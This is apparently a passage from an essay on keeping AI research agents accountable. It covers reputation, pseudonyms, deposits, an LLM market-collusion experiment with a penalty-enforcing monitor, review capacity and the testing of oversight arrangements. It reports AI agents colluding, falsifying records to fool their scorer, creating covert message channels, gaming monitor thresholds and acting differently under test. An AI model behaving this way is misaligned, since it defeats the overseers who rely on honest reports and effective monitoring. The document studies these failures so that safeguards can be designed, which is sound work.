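Retractions affect careers unevenly. *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2023) found that among retracted authors who stopped publishing, 45.9% did so in the year of the retraction or the year before. The figure excludes everyone who was still publishing in 2020, so the share of all retracted authors who quit at that point is lower. But authors with a retraction did leave earlier than similar authors without one, especially if they were beginners or the case attracted publicity. About three-quarters of the retracted papers received no online attention in the six months before and after the retraction.

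Authors who kept publishing after a retraction retained more of their old collaborators than similar authors did and found more new ones, though the collaborators who stayed were less senior. *The Ripple Effect of Retraction on an Author's Collaboration Network* (Sharma and Mukherjee, 2023) also found little change in whom retracted authors worked with. An official finding of misconduct does far more damage. Andrew Stern and colleagues reported in 2014 that researchers published a median of 91.8% fewer papers after the US Office of Research Integrity censured them, and their funding also dropped sharply.

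The penalty from a retraction can be severe, but few people face it. In the data Lu and colleagues used, journals retracted only about 14 in every 100,000 biomedical papers. Retraction cuts a paper's citations by more than half. A failed replication is a poor substitute because it seems to reduce citations much less, if at all, according to *Self-correction in science*.

### When careers reward unreliable work

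Reputation can also lower the quality of research if scientists earn it by publishing a lot. Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath modelled this in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016). In their simulation, laboratories choose how much effort to put into each study. More effort produces fewer false positives but also fewer papers. The laboratories that publish the most are the most likely to train new ones, which copy their methods with small variations. Over many generations, effort falls and false findings multiply, although no laboratory cheats or tries to do poor work. Replicating studies and penalizing laboratories whose results fail to replicate slows the decline in the model but doesn't stop it.

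The evidence from real careers is less clear. *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage* found that highly productive researchers were less likely than others to have a paper retracted and more likely to have one corrected. That counts against the idea that pressure to publish causes most fraud. It counts less against Smaldino and McElreath's model, because the weak methods it describes seldom lead to a retraction.

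With AI agents, the same selection could take days instead of generations. An operator can run a hundred versions of an agent, keep the one with the most accepted papers and copy it. If reviewers miss most errors, that version may well be the one whose errors are hardest to see. An operator who wants reliable agents should choose between versions by how often their results replicate, or by how well they do on tasks with known answers, and give little weight to the number of papers.

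### Why a disposable identity defeats reputation

Suppose cheating brings an agent's operator a gain of 100, and someone discovers it 20% of the time. If discovery destroys a standing worth 1,000 in future business, the expected loss is

$$0.2 \times 1{,}000 = 200.$$

That is more than the gain, so a self-interested operator stays honest. But now suppose the operator can abandon the disgraced agent and register a new one, with an equally good standing, for 50. The expected loss becomes

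$$0.2 \times 50 = 10,$$

and cheating pays. In general, the operator loses either the value of the standing or the cost of replacing it, whichever is smaller. Better detection can't fix this by itself. Even if every cheat came to light, the operator would lose 50 and keep 100. At a detection rate of 20%, a replacement has to cost more than 500 before honesty pays.

Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, when online markets and forums were new. In their model, strangers meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gains 1 if both cooperate, and neither gains anything if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the partner loses 1. Everyone can see the history of every name. Nearly everyone behaves well when names are permanent, because players can refuse to cooperate with anyone who has just cheated.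 If new names are free, a cheater can avoid this punishment by returning as a newcomer.

A community can still protect itself by treating all newcomers badly for a while. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. On eBay, for example, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer at once. The dues make a fresh name expensive, so people look after their old one. But honest newcomers pay as well. If a share $\alpha$ of the players leaves each round and new ones take their place, the average payoff per round is about

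$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2 - \alpha},$$

compared with 1 if everyone cooperated. At a turnover of 10% the community loses about 5% of the possible benefit, and at 25% it loses about 14%. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes.

Populations of AI agents could have a very high turnover, since operators create agents for single jobs and replace models every few months. Dues would then fall heavily on honest operators. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out that operators can also create identities automatically and run many at once. This allows a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. For example, fifty agents with the same owner can avoid dues by praising each other until they all look experienced.

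Since January 2026, AI agents have been able to register on the Ethereum blockchain under a proposed standard called ERC-8004, which also lets them rate one another. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined the registries on Ethereum and two other blockchains and found widespread manipulation on all three. Most of the registered identities were placeholders with no working agent behind them. A single piece of feedback, costing between 0.3 and 5.5 cents, was enough to fabricate a reputation. An agent's score on these registries is therefore very little help in judging how it has behaved.

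### What could replace an agent's reputation

Four arrangements could do some of the work that reputation does for people, and each depends on a different assumption.

| Arrangement | Why it might work | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation tied to the operator | All of an operator's agents share one record | Operators can't cheaply become someone else |
| Persistent agent identity | A bad record follows the agent | The system behind the identity stays the same |
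| Deposit forfeited on failure | The operator has money at stake from the first job | Someone can judge failures reliably |
| Measured track record | Users avoid agents that do badly | Tests resemble real work, and the tested version is the one in use |

The most direct remedy is to tie reputation to the operator, who will still be around to bear the penalty. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that every agent's identity should be traceable to a verified person or organisation. Software could then detect that fifty positive reviews came from one owner and ignore them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would extend the rule to agents created by other agents, so that an operator couldn't escape responsibility by having one agent create another.

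Forming a company is also cheap, which weakens this approach. If a shell company costs 500 to set up and verify, that cost would barely deter the cheat in the example and wouldn't deter one who stood to gain 1,000. The registry would have to record who ultimately owns each operator. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* suggests the cruder safeguard of grouping reviewers by where their money came from and capping each group's influence on a score.

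Some operators have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a scientist whose agent criticises a powerful laboratory. Friedman and Resnick propose a certificate that each person can obtain only once for a given community. The issuer checks the applicant's real identity but signs the new name without seeing it, like signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The holder stays anonymous but can't return under a second certified name. For AI agents, the issuer could give each operator one certificate, if it could tell operators apart.

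A persistent identity for the agent itself is easier to build but proves less. A cryptographic key can show that today's messages come from the same account as last year's, but the operator may have changed the model, instructions or tools since then. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that existing reputation methods don't directly address replaced code or agents that behave differently across topics. An operator could also sell a key with a good record to someone who wants to exploit that record. A careful registry would attach each rating to an exact version and treat an agent as partly new after a major change, which brings back the problem of how to treat newcomers.

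Deposits don't depend on history. Before a job, the operator hands over money that it will lose if the agent misbehaves. In the running example, a deposit above 500 is enough to deter misbehavior, because a 20% chance of losing it outweighs the gain of 100. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that an independent AI overseer decide whether the agent was malicious or negligent, and that the forfeited money go to the injured party or an insurance pool.

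How well deposits work depends on the overseer's accuracy. If it wrongly confiscates 2% of honest operators' deposits, a deposit of 500 costs them 10 per job on average. If it shares a blind spot with the agents, cheats who exploit it keep their deposits. Deposits also have to be held until faults are likely to surface, which for a research result could be years. Friedman and Resnick discuss a related problem with entry fees, where a fee large enough to deter rich participants from misbehaving keeps poor ones out. Refundable deposits reduce this problem, but a university group would still find it harder than a large company to tie up the money.

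Unlike the other three, a measured track record protects users without deterring anyone. Testers run the agent on many tasks with known answers and publish its error rate. A bad agent gains nothing from a new name, since the tests would find the same faults again. But an agent can pass every test and still cheat on a job that offers a much bigger reward. *Tempting the Agent* describes an operator that behaves well until a large enough reward comes along, then takes it and returns under a new identity.

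Users can protect themselves by limiting what they entrust to any one agent. If an agent has a reputation worth 1,000 and a 20% chance of losing it by cheating, its expected loss is 200. Its reputation therefore deters cheating only for gains of up to 200 and isn't enough protection on its own for jobs where cheating would bring more. *AgentValve* (2026) applies such a limit to payments. Each honest agent decides how much to risk on its contacts, and an attacker can't raise the total that honest agents have put at risk by inventing more identities.

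In research, it is best to base an agent's reputation on its operator's record. A journal could combine that record with a measured error rate for the exact version of the agent. It could also ask operators that have no record yet for a deposit, and refund it if their work holds up.

### An experiment with enforced penalties

Good evidence on whether penalties change what AI agents do is scarce. The most detailed test so far is the January 2026 market simulation by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, which compared enforced penalties with a written rule. It used a Cournot market, a standard model in economics in which firms choose how much to produce and the price follows from the total. For product $j$, with total output $Q_j$, the price is

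$$P_j = \alpha_j - \frac{Q_j}{\beta_j},$$

where $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ describe demand. The more the firms produce, the lower the price.

Each market had two firms and two products, and a language model ran each firm with instructions to maximise its long-run profit. The firms couldn't talk to each other, but they saw the past 30 rounds of prices, quantities and profits and could keep notes. Earlier research had found that language models in this position tend to divide the market. Each firm concentrates on one product and leaves the other to its rival, so both face less competition.

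The researchers measured this using concentration and specialisation. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product, which is 0.5 if two firms split the market equally and 1 if one firm has all of it. Specialisation measures how unevenly a firm spreads its output over the two products. The researchers compared both figures with the values competing firms would produce in the same market, and sorted each run into one of five tiers, from no evidence of collusion to severe collusion.

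They then tried three regimes. In one, the firms faced no rules. In another, the firms' instructions banned collusion and market division and warned that someone might be monitoring their decisions. In the third, software monitored the market and imposed penalties. Each regime had 90 runs, split equally among the six possible pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, including each model against a copy of itself.

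| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average tier (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Enforced penalties reduced collusion in all six line-ups. The written ban had no reliable effect, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. Pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as identical pairs.

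### The governance graph

The penalties came from what Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call a governance graph, a public file, fixed before the run starts, that lists every status a firm can have and every permitted move between them. A firm starts as active. If the software finds signs of market division, the firm receives a warning, then fines, and finally a suspension during which it can't produce anything. The fines take 35%, 75% and then 100% of the firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. Two rounds of improvement earn a credit that reduces the penalty, and the graph includes set routes back to good standing.

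Separate programs handle detection and punishment. The Oracle checks the public market data for suspicious patterns, using fixed thresholds and no language model. The Controller applies the penalty, but only if the file allows that move from the firm's current status. The Controller also records each step in a log that nobody can alter afterwards. Before every round, both firms receive a notice with their status, their penalties so far and advice on how to recover.

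Like any deterrent, the design works only if the expected penalty outweighs the extra profit from collusion. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in a companion paper, *Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety*. Training may leave a model with goals that its developer didn't intend, and well-behaved agents can slip into collusion when they interact. They therefore want to create an environment where following the rules is the most profitable choice, whatever the agent's goals. An auditor can also read the file and the log, which is much easier than working out a model's motives.

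The result is impressive, but the fines may not explain it. The Oracle looked for high concentration and specialisation, and the researchers scored the outcome on the same two measures. The notices also told firms to diversify across products, so a model that followed this advice would have scored well even if the fines had no effect on it. A fourth regime, with the notices but no fines, would have separated the effect of the advice from that of the fines.

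The software also penalized firms often, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions over the 90 runs. Only nine runs had no enforcement. Most firms therefore changed course after a warning or a fine, and the threat of penalties alone rarely prevented violations. That is acceptable when a violation costs consumers a little money for a few rounds, but much less so when an agent's first violation could cause serious harm.

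### Would penalties deter an agent outside the game?

The models had instructions to maximise profit, and the fines reduced it. An agent that writes research papers has no comparable quantity to maximise. Its operator might lose a deposit, but the agent will try to avoid this only if its training or instructions lead it to. Penalties on the operator are more dependable, because they work by getting a person to supervise the agent better or stop using it.

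Detection was also unusually easy. The Oracle had access to every firm's output in every round, where market division leaves an obvious trace, whereas fabricated data may leave no trace in a paper. In theory, a larger penalty can make up for a lower chance of discovery. An agent that weighed expected losses would treat a 50% chance of losing 200, a 5% chance of losing 2,000 and a 0.5% chance of losing 20,000 as the same threat, since each has an expected loss of 100. Nobody knows whether language models behave like this, but researchers could find out by running the market game with each pair of values. If collusion rose as discovery became less likely, large but unlikely penalties would be a poor safeguard.

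Penalties can also teach an agent to avoid detection. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents falsified their records to fool the program that scored them. The firms in the market game could not falsify their output, but they could have learned to stay just below the Oracle's thresholds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of fixed rules.

The artificial setting could bias the result in either direction. A model that recognises a simulation might behave better than usual in case it is being evaluated, or worse because no real customer will pay more. A more realistic trial would give agents small, real budgets and let them do ordinary work without signs of a test.

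The most important difference for agents that can be copied is that firms in the game could never leave. A firm with a long list of fines couldn't close down and return the next round under a new name with a clean record. A simple extension would let firms do this at a price the researchers could vary. If the cheap-pseudonym argument is right, the penalties would stop working once a new name cost less than the fines it avoided.

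### The reputation of developers

The companies that build AI models can't change their names as easily as AI agents can. They have brands, large investments and employees who could work elsewhere, so a bad reputation could hurt them badly. But it changes their conduct only if somebody they depend on acts on it, and the record so far is mixed.

General appeals have achieved little. In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading developer paused.

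Narrower criticism may be more effective. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a declaration of 11 September 2026, in which more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark. Later that month, OpenAI announced an independent group of mathematicians to advise it on how to assess and communicate new results. The declaration may have prompted this, but the timing doesn't prove it. OpenAI also didn't give up the practice the mathematicians had criticised, and it reported in the same announcement that its model had resolved more than 100 further open problems.

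The clearest case of public pressure changing a developer's conduct involved its treatment of staff. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and began releasing former employees from them. The complaint was specific, documents supported it, and the company could fix the problem quickly. The issue also mattered to current employees, whom OpenAI needed to keep. Pressure had a similar effect at Axon, which paused its armed drone project after its ethics advisers publicly resigned.

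Public ratings are meant to apply this pressure routinely. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, a panel of experts grades developers, and the best overall grade in the summer 2025 edition was a C+. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep much more powerful systems under control. Anthropic's grade rose from a C in the first edition to a C+, but the criteria changed in between, so the higher grade isn't good evidence of safer conduct. A better test of whether ratings improve conduct would be to publish them only for a random selection of specific practices and see whether companies improved those faster than the rest.

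A company that discloses an incident may suffer more than one that says nothing. In July 2026, OpenAI told the public that its agents had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed", and it let outside investigators in. Senators then called for new liability laws, and state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its documents. Scientists who report their own errors, by contrast, seem to escape the usual penalty. Fear for its reputation can therefore make a company less open, which is a strong reason to make reporting compulsory.

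Counts of reported incidents are also a poor measure of whether a developer has improved. Suppose a developer discloses five incidents one year and ten the next. Its agents may have become more dangerous, it may have run twice as many of them, or it may have searched its logs more thoroughly. Readers could distinguish these explanations only if the developer also published how much work its agents had done and how it had looked for incidents. Without this information, a rating based on incident counts would reward the developers that search least.

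## Putting the checks together and testing the arrangement

Every check takes time, and people have much less of it than AI agents do. An organisation that combines several checks has to decide which claims a machine can settle, which an agent can judge and which a person must read. It also has to test the combination, because checks that work well separately can overlap or interfere with one another.

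### More results than anyone can read

The agents that Gusev and Bernal Neira ran left them with more than seven months of checking. Only 22 of the 45 potential papers were complete drafts, and the rest existed as notes or as parts of one long summary. The written-up material ran to almost 1,700 pages, which would take about 85 hours to read once at three minutes a page, without checking any proofs. Some drafts claim to settle published conjectures in optimisation, and a computer may be able to verify those claims, but the eight programmes in catalysis propose laboratory experiments that nobody has run.

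The researchers' instructions required an agent with no memory of the work to review every result. Agents found every known error before a person had looked. But no people independently reviewed the same material, so nobody knows how many errors the agents missed.

Other groups have the same backlog. Google's research system ScientistTwo generated 86 papers, and human reviewers read 33 of them. In a survey that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, 46% of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time they saved checking its output.

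### Three levels of trust

Gusev and Bernal Neira distinguish three ways to establish that a result deserves trust:

- **A mechanical check** is a formal proof, a rerun or an automated test. It is the strongest evidence for what it covers, but it can't tell whether the author proved or computed the right thing.
- **Agent judgement** covers arguments, comparisons with earlier work and whether a formal statement matches the paper. It is cheap and easy to repeat, but Ding and colleagues point out that the reviewing agent usually comes from the same model family as the author.
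- **Human judgement** covers the same questions more slowly. Some results are also too much for people. Referees spent years on a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and could not certify it. A machine later did.

Each field would decide which level it requires for each kind of result. Agents take over judging a kind of result from people when audits on the field's own work, using the current model, show that agents judge it at least as well as people do. People take over again if a later audit shows otherwise. For questions with no known answer, such as whether a result is important, the field can check whether others later used or replicated the result. The field should publish the evidence for each change, with the model and the date.

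A field may also keep people involved even where agents judge as well as people do, either because a result could be dangerous or because people need to understand where the field is going. Gusev and Bernal Neira want fields to state such reasons openly, so that nobody mistakes a policy for a finding about what agents can do.

This scheme is sensible, but operators will have a reason to describe their claims as the kind that gets the lightest check, so somebody else has to sort them. The scheme also works better for single claims than for whole papers, since one paper may contain a formal proof, a simulation and a speculative conclusion. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) proposes reviewing claims one at a time, with a separate forecast of which ones most need checking and a budget for replicating them.

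### A month of claims

The figures in this example are invented. A journal receives 1,000 claims from AI agents in a month, and 100 of them are seriously wrong. Reruns expose 50 of the errors. Agents then review the remaining 950 claims and catch 30 more. To keep the arithmetic simple, neither check rejects a sound claim.

| Stage | Claims remaining | Serious errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 1,000 | 100 |
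| After reruns | 950 | 50 |
| After agent review | 920 | 20 |

The journal's experts have time to read 50 of the 920 accepted claims. If they choose at random, the number of wrong claims they can expect to read is

$$50 \times \frac{20}{920} \approx 1.1.$$

Now suppose the journal can identify 50 high-risk claims, perhaps because the agent reviewers disagreed about them, and that these contain ten of the 20 errors. The experts could find up to ten errors by reading these claims instead, for the same amount of work. If they noticed only a third of the errors, as the reviewers in the medical trials did, they would find about three.

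People should therefore spend most of their reading time where the other checks are weakest. But this leaves ten errors among 870 claims that nobody would read, and the journal would not notice if the number of errors grew, so it still needs some random checks. If the experts read 40 high-risk claims and ten random ones from the other 870, they will miss about two more errors a month in the high-risk group, but they can estimate the error rate in the rest.

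Ten random checks a month would reveal a rise in errors only slowly. If the error rate among the 870 rose from about 1% to 5%, the experts would find about three errors in six months, compared with 0.7 before. A journal that needs to know sooner has to check more randomly chosen claims.

The journal also can't work out the combined effect of the checks from their separate catch rates. Suppose agent review would catch 70 of the 100 errors by itself. If agent review and the reruns missed errors independently, 15 would get past both. In the example, 20 do, because 40 of the 70 are errors that the reruns catch anyway. The journal should measure its agent reviewers on claims that have already passed a rerun.

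The bigger threat is growth in the number of claims. With 5,000 claims a month and the same rates, 100 errors would pass both checks. The high-risk group would have 250 claims, 50 of them wrong. If experts could still read only 50 claims, they would find at most about ten errors on average, leaving about 90 instead of ten.

Rejecting more papers may not reduce reviewers' workload, because authors resubmit them. In *Science Utopia?*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate researchers who chose topics, submitted papers and competed for funding over several years. When authors could resubmit rejected papers, the load rose from 2.25 to 6.64 reviews per active reviewer. Stricter acceptance criteria increased review work by 14%. Adding researchers had little effect on the load, because the newcomers also reviewed. But an operator that adds a thousand author agents doesn't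 add any human reviewers, so a journal that receives their papers has to limit submissions.

### Seven principles and how they can backfire

Besides deciding who reads what, an organisation needs rules about who must review, who can overrule a decision and what happens after a mistake. Törnberg draws seven principles from research on how people manage shared resources and how communities produce reliable knowledge.

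| Principle | What it asks for | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contribution | Operators who submit work also help to review it | They write hasty reviews or trade favours, and newcomers struggle to get in |
| Accountable authority | Editors earn their powers through good decisions, and independent appeals can overturn them | Editors chase the performance measure, and established ones gain more power |
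| Separate functions | One judgement of whether a claim is sound, another of how much attention it deserves | The two groups of judges fail to coordinate, and sound but trivial claims pile up |
| Independent perspectives | Reviewers from different operators and model families give their verdicts separately | Reviewers can't share useful information, or the organiser picks weak ones because they are different |
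| Criticism and correction | Rewards for replications and well-founded challenges, and a record that authors and critics can update | Frivolous or strategic challenges take up reviewers' time |
| Human direction | People set the goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods | Agents pursue whatever the goals measure and neglect unexpected discoveries |
| Learning and adaptation | The organisation compares rules by experiment and revises them | Rules that worked separately fail together, or agents develop habits that get round them |

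Törnberg only asks whether separate functions and independent perspectives could harm coordination or information sharing, so the table goes a little further.

The principles can also conflict. A public record of every decision helps auditors, but it also helps agents that want to coordinate. Adopting only some of the principles can be risky too. Lovén, writing about policies to stop a few companies from dominating AI, argues that a partial set of remedies can do worse than none because people learn to exploit the part in force. The same argument applies to a journal that rewards reviews without checking their quality.

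Correction is probably the easiest principle to improve with AI. Tomašev and colleagues propose that when a replication fails, software should notify everyone whose work depends on the result. Few human readers trace a retracted finding through the papers that cite it, and without such notices, agents could build on a mistake hundreds of times before anyone told them.

### MoltJournal and credits for reviewing

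Törnberg has built MoltJournal, a journal for AI agents, around the first five principles in the table. Agents submit and review papers through a programming interface. Operators earn credits for adequate reviews and editorial decisions, and spend them to submit papers. A paper that needs more reviewing requires more credits. The journal holds operators responsible for their agents, records which models contributed, and keeps a public log of decisions. Its rules are in a versioned, machine-readable file, so anyone can tell which rules applied to a given paper.

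Credits address the capacity problem because an operator can't flood the journal without also supplying reviews. They don't guarantee good reviews, so Törnberg suggests having others review the reviews. Törnberg describes how the journal works but reports no measurements of how well it works. Getting people to take part may also be difficult. In the LessWrong post *ai agents publishing and reviewing scientific papers*, the builder of a similar platform wonders whether joining is too much trouble or the benefit isn't obvious, and says that even one or two participants would help.

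Similar schemes are spreading among human researchers. ICLR 2027 requires anyone who submits three or more papers to review at least six. *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design* (2026) proposes a credit system for reviewers. It notes that people can game such systems and recommends simulating them first.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran thousands of such simulations in *When Reviews Gate Access*. Their reviewers were also authors, and could mark down a rival's paper (sabotage) or give an ally's paper the top score (collusion). When everyone had the same submission limit, reviewers sabotaged rivals 10% of the time. When each author's limit depended on the scores of their earlier papers, reviewers did so 61% of the time, and the total value of the accepted papers fell by 13.5%, compared with 1.5% under equal limits. A credit system should therefore avoid linking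 an operator's future access to scores from its competitors.

Li and colleagues also worked out how often a colluding group gets to review its own papers. Suppose a paper gets $R$ reviewers, chosen at random from $A-1$ people, and its author has $m$ allies among them. The expected number of allies who review it is

$$E = \frac{Rm}{A-1}.$$

For a group of 20 in a pool of 10,000, with four reviewers per paper, $E$ is 0.0076, so fewer than 1% of the group's papers reach an ally. Many conferences let reviewers bid for the papers they want, however. If the conference grants each ally's bid with probability $\pi$, the chance that at least one ally gets the paper is at least

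$$1-(1-\pi)^m.$$

The size of the pool doesn't appear in this formula. If the conference grants 10% of bids, the chance is at least 86%. In the simulation, collusion got 0.24% of the group's papers accepted under random assignment and 42.7% with bidding. Agents don't have tastes that a journal needs to satisfy, so there is little reason to let them choose what they review. The journal can match papers to reviewers by tested ability and make the final choice at random.

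### Testing a whole arrangement

Törnberg proposes testing rules on matched groups of agents. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, did something similar with a market of four buyers and four sellers, played by language models. The agents realised 88.6% of the possible gains from trade when a central rule matched sealed bids, and 56.4% when the same agents bargained in random pairs. Changing the rules alone can evidently make a large difference.

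An improvement under new rules doesn't always come from the part that people credit for it. New rules may also bring extra steps or more computing. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, therefore compared each rule with a deliberately broken copy. The credit due to the rule is

$$\Gamma = (\text{gain with the working rule}) - (\text{gain with the broken copy}).$$

A journal could test whether provenance records help reviewers by giving some reviewers the correct record and others the record of a different study. If both groups improve equally, the improvement did not come from the information in the records. It may have come from spending longer on the paper.

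In one of Han's simulations, auditing 10% of reports roughly doubled a group's accuracy, from 26.5% to 53.5%. But when the auditors couldn't tell false reports from true ones, penalties made no difference, however severe they were.

A test also needs several groups under each set of rules. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, ran a simulated town of AI agents 79 times and found large differences between runs with identical rules. Suppose the share of planted errors that a group catches typically varies by 10 percentage points from run to run (an invented figure). With $n$ groups under each set of rules, the difference between the two averages varies by about

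$$10 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

points through luck alone. That is 14 points with one group on each side and 4.5 points with ten. A thousand claims inside one group are no substitute, because the agents in it influence each other. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also registered their plans in advance and reported every run, which was a useful precaution because they had helped to design the system they were testing.

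The tester should submit planted errors the same way as ordinary work and run them through every stage, recording which check catches each one and how much human time it takes. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* suggests judging an arrangement by the verified errors it finds per unit of human oversight, including on novel work. In the journal example, that would be up to 0.2 errors per claim read in the high-risk group and about 0.02 per claim read at random. The tester should also report the errors that every check missed, because an arrangement could score well on this measure by having people read only the easiest cases.

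Unauthorised coordination needs a separate measure. Törnberg warns that an arrangement can make agents more productive while weakening accountability, and a single combined score would hide this. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) recounts that the agents in the Hugging Face incident turned a shared software cache into a message board, then invented mailboxes, recruiters and cryptographic signatures. A tester could leave a similar channel open inside a sealed environment and count how often agents use it without permission. The tester should also instruct some agents to cheat, since testing only well-behaved agents reveals little about how well the rules handle cheating.

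Asaria and colleagues already run a society of about 10,000 research agents that could be used for such tests. Lead agents compete for computing time by submitting proposals, which a panel of three AI judges scores. Sceptic agents can win funding to challenge published results, and they never exchange messages with the agents they check. A person sets the budget and the calls for proposals but doesn't assign tasks to the agents. The society's best-known result so far is a way to train language models with about 30% less computing. The groups that tested it do not yet agree on the result, which is encouraging because it suggests that the sceptics and rival groups aren't simply approving each other's work.

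But Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared the society with unorganised agents, or with a central planner, on the same computing budget, so nobody can tell how much its rules contribute. The society also has its own capacity problem, since one small call drew almost a hundred proposals. The researchers are considering an application fee, a limit on proposals from each laboratory and a quick first screening.

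AI companies are harder to test than agents because there are too few of them to form matched groups. A regulator could still learn something by introducing a new rule company by company in random order, or by applying it to randomly chosen projects within each company. With six companies, the second approach would give much clearer results.

### A trial with the rules set beforehand

An arrangement that does well with artificial groups is ready for a trial on real work. The organiser might choose one field and a few kinds of claim that would do little harm if they were wrong, and set an end date. A random share of the claims should go through the old process as well, for comparison.

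Before the trial starts, the organiser should write down what would make the checks tighter or looser. By the time results arrive, there will be a backlog, and everyone involved will have a reason to prefer faster approval. The rules could look like this:

| What happens | What the organiser does |
|---|---|
| In two audits in a row, agents miss no more serious errors than people do on the same claims | Moves that kind of claim to agent judgement |
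| In one audit, agents miss more | Moves it back at once and rechecks claims accepted since the last good audit |
| The model or its instructions change | Returns to closer checking until the new version passes |
| Agents trade approvals or use a forbidden channel | Stops accepting claims until someone has examined the messages |
| The queue of unread high-risk claims exceeds a month's work | Takes in fewer claims |

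These rules make it quicker to tighten checks than to loosen them, because an unnecessary check wastes some time, while a missing one can let errors spread into later work. The last rule is easy to forget, but if people can read only 50 claims a month, moving 500 a month back to human judgement achieves nothing unless the organiser also slows the supply.

Someone who doesn't benefit from faster approval should apply the rules. In a company, that probably means a person outside the team that runs the agents.

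### Warning signs

An oversight arrangement can stop working even while all its paperwork stays in order. The following signs don't prove that anything is wrong, but each is a good reason to investigate.

| Sign | What may have gone wrong | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The acceptance rate keeps rising | Authors have learned what the reviewers like | Mix old and new claims and have experts judge them without dates |
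| Reviewers never disagree | They copy each other or share a blind spot | Plant errors, and hide earlier verdicts |
| People sign off faster than they could read | They approve work unread | Put an obvious error in the middle of a document |
| The same operators keep reviewing each other | They trade favours | Send some of their papers to outsiders |
| Random checks find nothing for months | The experts have stopped looking carefully | Plant errors in the sample |
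| Challenges and appeals disappear | People think complaining is pointless | Ask them, and check how past complaints ended |
| More people ask for a human reviewer | They have lost confidence in the agents | Compare their reasons with the measured error rate |

When an organisation requires a person to approve everything, that person will by default approve quickly. Gusev and Bernal Neira warn that people whose careers depended on how many reviews they completed would approve more than they could read.

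Headline figures can also improve while other outcomes get worse. In Jin and colleagues' simulation, doubling the number of papers each project could submit raised the number of accepted papers by 63–69% at universities. But when grant money did not grow to match, the share of the original researchers still active after ten years fell from 39% to 24%.

### Whether results from artificial groups carry over

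The main objection to this testing is that agents in an experiment may not behave like the ones that later do the work. The experiments so far give plenty of reason to worry about this.

Results depend heavily on the model. In Chupilkin's market, Google's Gemini realised all of the possible gains when a central rule matched the bids, but only 35% when traders arrived one at a time and could accept or post offers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet did better under the second set of rules than under the first. A tester who used one model could easily recommend the wrong rules for the other.

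Simulated agents can also behave differently from real models. Han's simulated agents misreported when they benefited from it, which is why audits helped so much. When Han put real language models in a similar position, they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so audits had no misconduct to deter. Li and colleagues found that sabotage lowered the value of accepted papers when simple programs made the decisions. When models from the Chinese company DeepSeek played the same game with a fixed submission limit, allowing sabotage raised the value by about 8%. Fewer authors chose to submit nothing in those runs, which may explain the difference.

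Findings about people are also an unreliable guide to how AI agents will behave. For human offenders, the certainty of punishment seems to matter more than its severity. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues made punishment more certain in their simulated town, the worst offender carried on as before, though crime mostly fell among the other agents. In one study, the median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour.

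These differences give more reason to doubt a good result than to skip the test. If agents get around a set of rules in a small experiment, the rules have a weakness that somebody can fix before it matters. If the agents behave well, they may have recognised the test, lacked a good enough reason to cheat, or not been capable enough to find the weakness. Artificial groups are therefore most useful for rejecting bad arrangements with little effort. Arrangements that pass still need a trial on real work, and another test when the models change.
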